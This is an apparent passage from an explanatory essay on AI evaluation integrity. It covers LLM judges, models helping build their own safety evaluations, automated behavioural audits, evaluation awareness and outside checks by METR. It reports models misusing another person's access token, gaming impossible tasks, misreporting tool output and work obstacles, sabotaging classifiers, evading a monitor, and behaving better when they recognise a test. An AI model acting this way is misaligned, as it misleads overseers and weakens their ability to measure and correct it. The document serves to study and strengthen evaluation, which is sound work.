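- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

Let ρ be the correlation between the true labels and the judge's verdicts. Each trusted label used with the judge is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels used without it, and no unbiased method does better than the combined method described above. Under the last assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so each trusted label is worth at most two. An evaluation that would need 1,000 trusted labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with one.

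An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 tasks right and the judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, the judge fails all ten wrong outputs, and its mistakes are ten correct outputs that it also fails. Half of the outputs it fails are then correct, so a fail is only weak evidence of an error, and each trusted label is worth 1.98 labels used without the judge. If the model is 80% accurate and the judge agrees with the trusted labels 80% of the time, the best possible value is 1.6.

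A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the tested model can save more labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, each label is worth at most 2/ε. In the running example, the judge is wrong about 15% of the outputs and the model gets 40% wrong, so the limit is 5.3, but the actual value is 1.9. If the model improves and the judge's error rates stay the same, the value drops to 1.6 at 90% accuracy and 1.4 at 95%.

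In experiments with models from 2024 and pass/fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found values above two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The theorem does not rule out larger savings. Choosing more carefully which outputs to label can help, and so can accepting some bias, as Shen and colleagues do.

If a model judges itself by answering each question again and comparing the two answers, a consistent model will pass all its outputs, so its verdicts save no labels. Dorner and colleagues give a closely related result for yes/no questions. If the judge fails on every question that the tested model gets wrong, and on some others, each label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. This limit falls to 1 as the two models become the same.

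Judging can also be easier than doing the task. A model may struggle to repair a program but easily detect from a log that the repair failed. Its agreement with trusted labels can then be higher than its own accuracy, and the limit of two no longer applies. An evaluator who relies on this higher agreement has to show it on the model's own outputs, because agreement measured on other models' outputs could hide the same problem as the borrowed q0 of 0.90.

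## Safety evaluations that the tested model helped to build

Checking a grader against trusted labels can reveal its errors, but a fault elsewhere in the code can still drop failed runs, cut off successful ones or total the results incorrectly. In February 2026, two developers disclosed that a new model had helped with its own evaluations. In a safety evaluation, the model's goals matter as well as the quality of its code.

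### Two disclosures in February 2026

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a document about the model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that staff used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges the risk that a *misaligned* model, one with goals that its developer did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities.

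The disclosure appears in the part of the card that explains the release decision, but it doesn't specify which evaluations the model helped to build. The model may have worked on tests of dangerous capabilities, on tests of its own goals and conduct, or only on ordinary benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents similar work as an achievement. The Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment, and "diagnose test results and evaluations". Engineers also used Codex to adapt the agent harness to the new model.

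In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out a small evaluation of itself from start to finish. A researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn than its predecessor. The model wrote several simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies from users, and signs of progress. It ran these rules over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that the agent made more progress per turn. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any comparison of the rules with a human reading of the logs, or discuss risks to the evaluations.

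GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI classified as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could automate an attack from start to finish, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Such a precaution limits the damage from a faulty evaluation, because the safeguards apply even if no test has shown that the model is dangerous.

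### Anthropic's two reasons and the charge of circularity

Anthropic thinks the risk from Opus 4.6 was not significant because it believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not reassured, and in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) he describes most of the system card as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". He quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who credits Anthropic for its openness but adds that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and calls for independent evaluators with real authority. He also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who compares the arrangement to Anthropic marking its own homework.

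Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, and Mowshowitz thought that its release would probably have been fine after proper testing. They worry that the procedure might not expose a dangerous successor. The phrase "minimal or no supervision" also seems too strong. Anthropic reports that experts spent hundreds of hours on the alignment assessment, in which people read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. But models screened far more transcripts and often determined which ones people saw.

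The narrower charge of circularity applies to Anthropic's second reason. If Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, it might have altered the tests that would have revealed them. The tests would then have found nothing, just as they would with a safe model.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models trained in a certain way have dangerous goals, and that a sound evaluation passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. Then 931 safe models and 4 dangerous ones pass, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 4 in 935, or about 0.4%, down from 2% before the test.

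Now suppose that dangerous models can influence the evaluation and that 90% of them pass. Of the 949 models with clean results, 18 are then dangerous, or 1.9%. A clean result barely lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from the original 2%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from that low starting probability, which corresponds to Anthropic's first reason.

A second test that the model did not influence can restore what the first one lost. If the second test is as accurate as the sound evaluation and its errors are independent, about 884 of the 931 safe models and about 4 of the 18 dangerous ones pass it. The chance that a passing model is dangerous falls back to 0.4%. The circularity therefore weakens only the evidence that passed through the model's own code.

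The first reason doesn't depend on tests of Opus 4.6, so it isn't circular in the same way. But confidence in a training method comes partly from evaluations of earlier models. If models helped to build those evaluations too, some of the same doubt applies to the first reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates these lines of argument for later models. It argues that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment unlikely. The training process itself and experiments with deliberately adversarial training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes overall that such misalignment is very unlikely. Four moderately strong arguments can support a stronger conclusion, but they support it less if they share a weakness.

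### Evidence that did not depend on the model's repairs

The Opus 4.6 card uses several kinds of evidence about the model's goals, and a faulty or altered evaluation program would have affected some much more than others.

| Evidence | Who or what collected and judged it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | Claude Opus 4.5, as both questioner and scorer | Depends on Anthropic's evaluation code and on one model family |
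| Review of training transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same |
| Reports from internal pilot use | Anthropic staff | Includes only what people noticed |
| Monitoring of internal coding | Opus 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 analysing what it flagged | Covered about 10% of actions |
| Interpretability | Researchers, using several tools built from Claude models | One tool was a version of Opus 4.6 |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Three working days with an early version |
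| Tests by Apollo Research | Apollo | Too preliminary for a formal assessment |

Reports from pilot use are probably the best evidence from inside the company, because they come from people doing their ordinary work. They revealed real problems, such as when Opus 4.6 needed to log in to the code-sharing site GitHub, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. Staff saw no signs of systematic deception in hundreds of observations, but people notice reckless acts more easily than a small, plausible change to a scoring rule.

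*Interpretability* research studies the activity inside a model's network, so it doesn't have to rely on what the model says. But it isn't fully independent here. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary language. Anthropic made it by further training an early version of Opus 4.6, and in one analysis Sonnet 4.5 graded the descriptions. Other methods use the network's activity more directly, but they also need software that a model could have helped to write.

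Two of Anthropic's tests address tampering more directly. In the first, a model worked in Anthropic's own codebase and was told to write a *classifier*, a program that sorts text, for a purpose the test designers expected it to dislike. It could do the job, refuse openly, or secretly write a classifier that worked badly. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes sabotaged the classifier, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic cautions that the scenario is somewhat leading and contrived.

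For the second test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a random sample of 9,000 past requests from internal use of Claude Code and found no sabotage. If the check would have recognised sabotage, the true rate on such requests is probably below 1 in 3,000. Both tests ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, so the circularity argument applies to them too.

The risk of tampering also depends on a model's ability to hide it. In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a weaker model that monitored them. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of attempts, more often than earlier models. The models were following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 would try this unprompted. It suggests that sustained tampering would have risked detection, though busy staff may be less attentive than a dedicated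 monitor.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no sabotage of safety research in its own tests. It warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and might have missed sabotage that happens only very rarely. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, first received a version of the model on January 24. It saw no egregious misalignment, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. In a summary approved by both Apollo and Anthropic, Apollo states that its work is not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

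The critics are right that the second reason is weaker than it looks, at least if Opus 4.6 worked on the alignment tests. The evidence from outside those tests supports Anthropic's conclusion, but there isn't much of it. The case in February rested mostly on beliefs about training and on the model's limited abilities.

Outside evaluators can also depend on the developer's code. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) used access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and some information from Anthropic to make its observations about that model. A fault in Anthropic's scoring code could therefore have affected METR's conclusions.

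### Mistakes in code that nobody fully understands

Anthropic also warns in the same passage that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A well-meaning model with no hidden goals can still write a change that breaks an evaluation, so neither of Anthropic's two reasons addresses this danger.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the harmful errors are false fails, which make the model look less capable and therefore safer. They benefit a developer trying to show that a model can't help with an attack. In other tests, the concern is usually false passes, which benefit, for example, a developer advertising a coding model.

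Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves more than half of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 48 and fails 32, and the test environment crashes on the other 20. Someone asks the model to stop the crashes from interrupting the evaluation, and it writes a fix that records each crash as a failed attempt. The evaluation now finishes without errors and reports 48%, which is below the threshold, even though the model solved 60% of the 80 tasks that ran to completion.

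Honest mistakes should sometimes raise the score and sometimes lower it, but people don't investigate both equally. Staff recheck a result that would delay a release, so they are likely to find the mistake behind it. When they are short of time, they have less reason to question a result that lets the release go ahead.

Some of Opus 4.6's known habits make such mistakes more likely. When Anthropic gave it deliberately impossible coding tasks, it resorted to a trick in 50% of them, and in 23% when the prompt told it to report unreasonable tasks instead. A broken evaluation can resemble an impossible task, especially if the model is asked to make the errors go away. During training, Anthropic also saw versions of the model declare a programming task complete because some of the tests had passed.

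Opus 4.6 has also misreported a tool's output. The tool gave 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the model's internal calculations and found that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer had outweighed the tool's output. Anthropic found no sign that the model had set out to deceive, although features associated with deception became active after it wrote the number. A model that did the same when analysing test results would report the measurements it expected in place of surprising ones, which are often the first clue that something is wrong.

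Anthropic has corrected several of the card's benchmark scores since publication. An improved program for detecting cheating found three runs on BrowseComp in which Opus 4.6 had reached the answer by an unintended route, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test with several agents working together, the program found 11 such runs. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those problems, the agents still solved 8 of them. The errors were small, and Anthropic doesn't attribute them to code that a model wrote, but they show that faults can remain after release even in well-known benchmarks that many people examine, whereas few outsiders can examine a confidential test of dangerous capabilities.

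These faults don't depend on the model's motives, so ordinary checks of a scorer can catch them, as long as someone reruns the checks after every repair. In the hacking example, counting crashed runs before and after the fix would have exposed the problem.

### Mitigations and later judgments of risk

In February, Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk to evaluation integrity and developing mitigations, but did not name any. Its August *Risk Report* covers monitoring during training and evaluations, isolation of the environments they run in, and reviews of *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code).

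A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour might catch deliberate tampering, but it could miss an honest mistake in a scoring rule because the mistake looks like normal work. A reviewer can catch both if they understand the change and have time to test it. A reviewing model from the same family as the model that wrote the change may share its misunderstanding.

The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Anthropic had tried something similar in February, when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to internal reports and evaluation results and asked it for an overall judgment of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 criticised Opus 4.6 for being too eager to finish tasks and for having weaker safeguards when operating a computer through a graphical interface. Anthropic found the criticism largely fair but did not think Claude could yet serve as an independent authority on such questions.

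Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It did so because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of the models' work on evaluation code. Later that month, Anthropic also estimated the risk as low for Claude Opus 5.5.

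Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk remained low in November. He also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. If he is right, a small error in one score would rarely change a decision, but people outside Anthropic would also find it hard to tell which scores mattered, and so which parts of the code most need checking.

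### How an automated behavioural audit works

Much of the evidence about a model's conduct now comes from *automated behavioural audits*, in which one model questions another and a model scores the conversation. Anthropic describes the audit of Opus 4.6 in detail:

1. Researchers write short instructions, called *seeds*, that each describe a worrying situation. There were about 770 of them.
2. An auditor model turns each seed into a scenario. It writes the messages of an imaginary user, invents tools and their outputs, and can go back and try another approach.
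3. The tested model, or *target*, responds as it would to a real user.
4. A filter looks for details in the auditor's scenario that are needlessly unrealistic.
5. A scorer model reads the transcript and rates it on more than twenty qualities, such as deception of the user, cooperation with misuse, and sabotage.
6. The program averages the ratings over about 2,400 investigations, roughly three for each seed.

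The auditor and the scorer were versions of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses them can't play a malicious user convincingly.

Here too, an average can hide serious cases. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons in a quarter of cases might get the same middling score for cooperation with misuse as one that always helps to spoil a friend's birthday party. The audit also covers far fewer conversations than a released model has, so it will miss some very rare failures.

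Anthropic has tested the method on models that it trained to sabotage the company, much as an evaluator might test a scorer on known wrong answers. The audit identified these models when a human reviewer took part, but the scores alone did not reliably separate them from models that were merely erratic.

The audit found Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 about equally well behaved. Since versions of Opus 4.5 did the scoring, any preference for its own conduct would have made Opus 4.6 look worse by comparison. A shared blind spot would have improved both models' scores and left the comparison unchanged. At least one reader of the later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has objected that when Anthropic's evaluators come mostly from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The criticism is that Anthropic is more confident than its methods allow, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

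Suppose every Claude model has learned that borrowing a colleague's password is acceptable when a job is urgent. The auditor may not test for this, the target will do it when a job is urgent, and the scorer may count it as initiative. Adding another Claude model would not help.

Pilot use, which was separate from the audit, has already revealed a similar gap in it. Staff noticed that Opus 4.6 took risky actions without permission, and Anthropic then built new tests to measure this. The audit had a measure for ignoring explicit limits but none specifically for overeagerness. People chose the audit's measures, so models' assumptions did not cause this gap.

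Evaluators can replace some of the models that run an audit with models from other developers. Anthropic also ran Petri, an open-source version of the audit, with auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI and scorers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Across 362 investigations per model, Opus 4.6 was the best or close to the best of the models tested on the safety measures. This makes it unlikely that its good results came only from Claude models favouring Claude. Seeds written by one developer can still leave out the same situations, whichever models run the audit.

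According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of that part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had previously used an older model as auditor and scorer to avoid self-grading. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The two models produced consistent trends, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This is useful evidence against self-preference, but two Claude models that overlook the same behaviour would also produce consistent trends.

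### Models that recognise a test

An audit can give misleading results even if its code is correct and its scorer is fair, because the target model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

A model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless its harness stores notes or records of the conversation later become training data, so working on an evaluation does not by itself teach the model to recognise it. A developer who lets a model repair the tests used to evaluate it therefore has a good reason to keep records of that work out of training.

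The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the system card, show why that measure can mislead.

| Result | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
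| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation much less often than the earlier models but was better at recognising it. Someone who looked only at the first row would have concluded that awareness was falling. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did.

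Anthropic therefore also examined Opus 4.6's internal activity. Researchers recorded this activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and took the difference between the two recordings. The resulting pattern seems to represent being tested. The researchers then repeated the audit while suppressing this pattern, to see how the model behaved when it was less likely to recognize a test.

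Of the four patterns tested, one moderately increased misaligned behaviour when suppressed, to a level above the normal level of Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a developer. Suppressing unrelated patterns had much less effect, so the increase was not just a result of interfering with the network.

This could mean that Opus 4.6 behaves somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test. It could also mean that the same pattern helps the model recognise suspicious requests, in which case suppressing it would make the model worse at spotting real misuse too. The method also didn't remove awareness completely. In a separate check on one scenario, signs of unspoken awareness became less frequent but remained fairly common, so the full effect of awareness may be larger than the experiment measured.

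Later models show more internal signs of awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The corresponding figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

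The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then assigns the score. A score of 1 means no sign that the model is aware of being tested. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean that the investigator has connected the awareness to a concrete choice. The 29% for Mythos Preview is based on a looser standard, which only requires the model to consider that it might be in a test, so the two figures don't show a rise from 29% to 43%.

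As cheema points out, the figure doesn't measure how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might have chosen to refuse a harmful request, or only to remark that the scenario looked artificial.

Without that information, even a precise count of transcripts showing awareness is little help in estimating how often the model misbehaves in real use. Suppose that an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misbehaviour in 10, all of them among the 570 in which awareness played no part. If awareness made no difference to whether the model misbehaved, the true rate is 1%. If the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 430 as in the 570 had it not been aware, the true rate is 10 in 570, or 1.8%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all 430, the true rate is 44%.

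The extreme case is very unlikely, but it is consistent with the 43% figure. Narrowing the range requires an experiment that changes the model's awareness and measures how its behavior changes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. The 43% also includes the judge's errors. To correct for them, an evaluator would need a calibration set of transcripts in which the model's awareness is already known, but there is no ground truth for a state inside a network.

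## Checking a self-run score from outside

In an outside check, the evaluator replaces some parts of the evaluation with parts that the tested model did not write, and keeps the rest the same. Which parts to replace depends on the claim. To check a claim that a model solves 80% of a set of tasks in an agent harness it built, the evaluator keeps the model, the agent harness and the tasks, and replaces the grader and the code that adds up the results. If the claim is that the model is good at this kind of work in general, the evaluator has to change the tasks too. An evaluator who replaces everything at once can't explain why the new score differs from the first.

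In an invented example, a model writes the tasks, the tests and the scoring code, attempts 100 tasks and reports 80%. Its summary script left out five tasks that ended in errors, so the 80% is really 76 passes out of 95. In 10 of those passes, the model copied a published fix and would have failed without it. In another 6, its work was wrong but passed a weak test. That leaves 60 sound passes out of 100 tasks. The tasks also happen to suit the model, which would solve only about 45% of the tasks its users bring.

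### Six checks, from cheap to costly

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and publish the harness | Wrong formulas, dropped tasks, stored answers, later changes to the code | Anything that happened only during the runs | The code, with a fixed version |
| Rerun it elsewhere | Lucky runs, old stored results, dependence on one machine | Faults in the code, which the rerun repeats | The code, the tasks and the same version of the model |
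| Read the raw logs | Copied answers, obstacles that the summary omits | Remembered answers, wrong reference answers | Complete logs, including the output of tools |
| Regrade a random sample by hand | False passes and false fails | Rare errors, unrepresentative tasks | The outputs and someone able to judge them |
| Use a harness written by others | Faults in the model's scoring, time limits and summaries | Faults in the tasks and in the new harness | The model, the tasks and a budget for new runs |
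| Commission an evaluator with its own tasks | Unrepresentative tasks, misunderstandings built into the whole test | Abilities that the new tasks don't measure | The model, often before release, and time |

Publishing the code takes almost no effort. In the example, a careful reader would find the rule that drops errors and correct the score to 76%. The evaluator should freeze the code before the final run, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the published version produced the score.

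Rerunning the same code would give about 80% again, since it would make the same mistakes. If a rerun gives a different score, it may have tested a different model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, who built a standard evaluation harness for agents, found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various providers, could also serve copies of a model at different numerical precision under one name.

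An evaluator who read the logs would find the 10 copied fixes and lower the score to 66%. The model's own summary is a poor substitute for the logs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in two of its tests, its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model like this writes up its own evaluation, a run that failed because of a missing file may look like an ordinary failure. The log will still contain the error message if the logging code works. If the tested model also wrote that code, the evaluator needs a separate record, such as one from the service that handles all calls to the model.

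Regrading by hand can find the 6 false passes, but a random sample of 20 of the 76 passes has a 15% chance of missing all 6. The sample should also include failed outputs, or it can't reveal false fails. A larger sample can serve as a calibration set.

A harness written by others would count the five errors correctly. It wouldn't necessarily catch the false passes, because the weak tests are part of the tasks and the new harness would run them unchanged. If the evaluator replaces the agent harness too, a lower score may only mean that the model has lost a harness that suited it.

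Only an evaluator with other tasks would discover the 45%.

### What standard harnesses and logs revealed

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tried several of these checks on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their evaluation harness, HAL, accepts any agent that can take a task and return its answers through a simple interface. It keeps the agent's code separate from the benchmark's and automatically records the agent's calls to the model, whoever wrote the agent. They used it for 21,730 runs of nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total.

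Published scores had been a weak basis for comparing these models, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of them in the same agent harness. Running the models in common harnesses and recording their costs showed that some differences were smaller than expected or went the other way. Higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model think for longer, lowered accuracy in most runs. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

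A standard harness also needs a lot of repair. Kapoor and colleagues fixed many bugs in LiteLLM, a library that gives access to models from different developers, and helped fix critical bugs in the software that recorded the runs. When OpenAI stopped accepting a certain setting for two of its models, several agent harnesses broke. Some agent harnesses can fail without an error message, which makes the model look worse than it is. A model that writes its own harness will run into the same problems, and fewer people will use its harness and report faults.

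The logs revealed problems that the scores did not. With the help of Docent, a tool that uses a model to search logs, Kapoor and colleagues examined the runs on four benchmarks and found the following:

- Some agents searched for the benchmark on the Hugging Face website to look up the answer.
- In a simulated airline's customer service, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark score usually counts this as one more failed task, although a real customer would regard it as much worse than an unanswered request.
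- The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, told agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information and then gave no answer, because it wasn't sure that the information was sufficient.
- One agent harness for the airline benchmark, TAU-bench, leaked data that invalidated its results. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded that harness from the analysis.

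None of the tested models had written the leaking harness, so a harness can contaminate a model's score even if the model didn't write it. Rerunning the leaking harness would have reproduced the leak.

The runs produced more than 2.5 billion tokens of logs, which would take one person over 60 years to read full-time, so a model has to do most of the searching. That model may overlook the same things as the model that produced the logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, so others can search them with different models and different questions. A developer can't easily publish the logs of a confidential safety test.

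### How METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, shows how much an outside evaluator can learn by using its own tasks. METR wanted to know how much the model could contribute to AI research and development. It accessed the model through an *API*, which lets a program send requests to the model, and used the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic also filled in a questionnaire, and METR interviewed an Anthropic researcher.

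METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on *verifiable* tasks (tasks where a program can check success). METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based the first conclusion mainly on the Speedrun result and what Anthropic had told it. Only the Speedrun result was independent of Anthropic's evaluation code, and the published summary doesn't show how much each contributed.

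According to METR's note on independence, nobody paid METR for the evaluation, and METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. The observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before publication, and METR's later work refers to the version it tested as "Model 3 Early". If Anthropic trained the model further after that date, the conclusions apply to the released model only as far as the two versions are alike.

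Outside evaluators also have limited time. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. It said that it did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to judge the model's alignment. A developer can't cite such an evaluation as outside confirmation on either point.

An evaluator can also run out of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper bound. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. METR said it would need more time,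 more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

For now, people have to write most of those harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that an outside evaluator can't yet let a model choose what to measure, even a model from another developer. The test was of research judgment, so models may still be able to write ordinary test suites.

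### Reviewing the argument as well as the score

An outsider can also check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had reached the top of the range on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

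METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the section's conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate. The most important question in the employee survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have given the same result whether every employee thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

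Other problems could have pushed the answers toward low risk. Anthropic told employees in the title and introduction that the survey would help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and asked in the key table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked them to clarify, but didn't ask those whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

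METR found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured these employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, uneven rechecking like this can bias a benchmark score even when everyone is honest.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. A better survey would not have closed this gap in the argument.

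The review led to corrections. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, including the claim about what the participants believed, so it prepared a second version of the review that omitted two of its criticisms. But METR began the review in March, after the release of Opus 4.6, and evidence from months of public use isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, was less favorable to Anthropic. METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but it considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access, including a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data.

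### Where the evaluator still depends on the developer

The developer decides what an evaluator can see and often has some control over what the evaluator can publish. METR's terms have varied. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard non-disclosure agreement. In November 2026 it published a much more detailed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

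| Subject of METR's work | What METR could use | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Sensitive information from OpenAI | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Unpublished documents and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto it, and did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | API access, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text |
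| AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact unpublished information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

More access has not always given the public more evidence. In the October assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. They at least know this, because METR had the right to report whether its findings depended on redacted material.

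Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes the company's general approach. A team from METR now has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't make all relevant information public, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. Evaluators must have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and must be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

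These terms followed a dispute. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications, although both had publicly promised editorial independence. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what someone needs to judge a model's risk.

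Both companies told Reuters that they want more limited control, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

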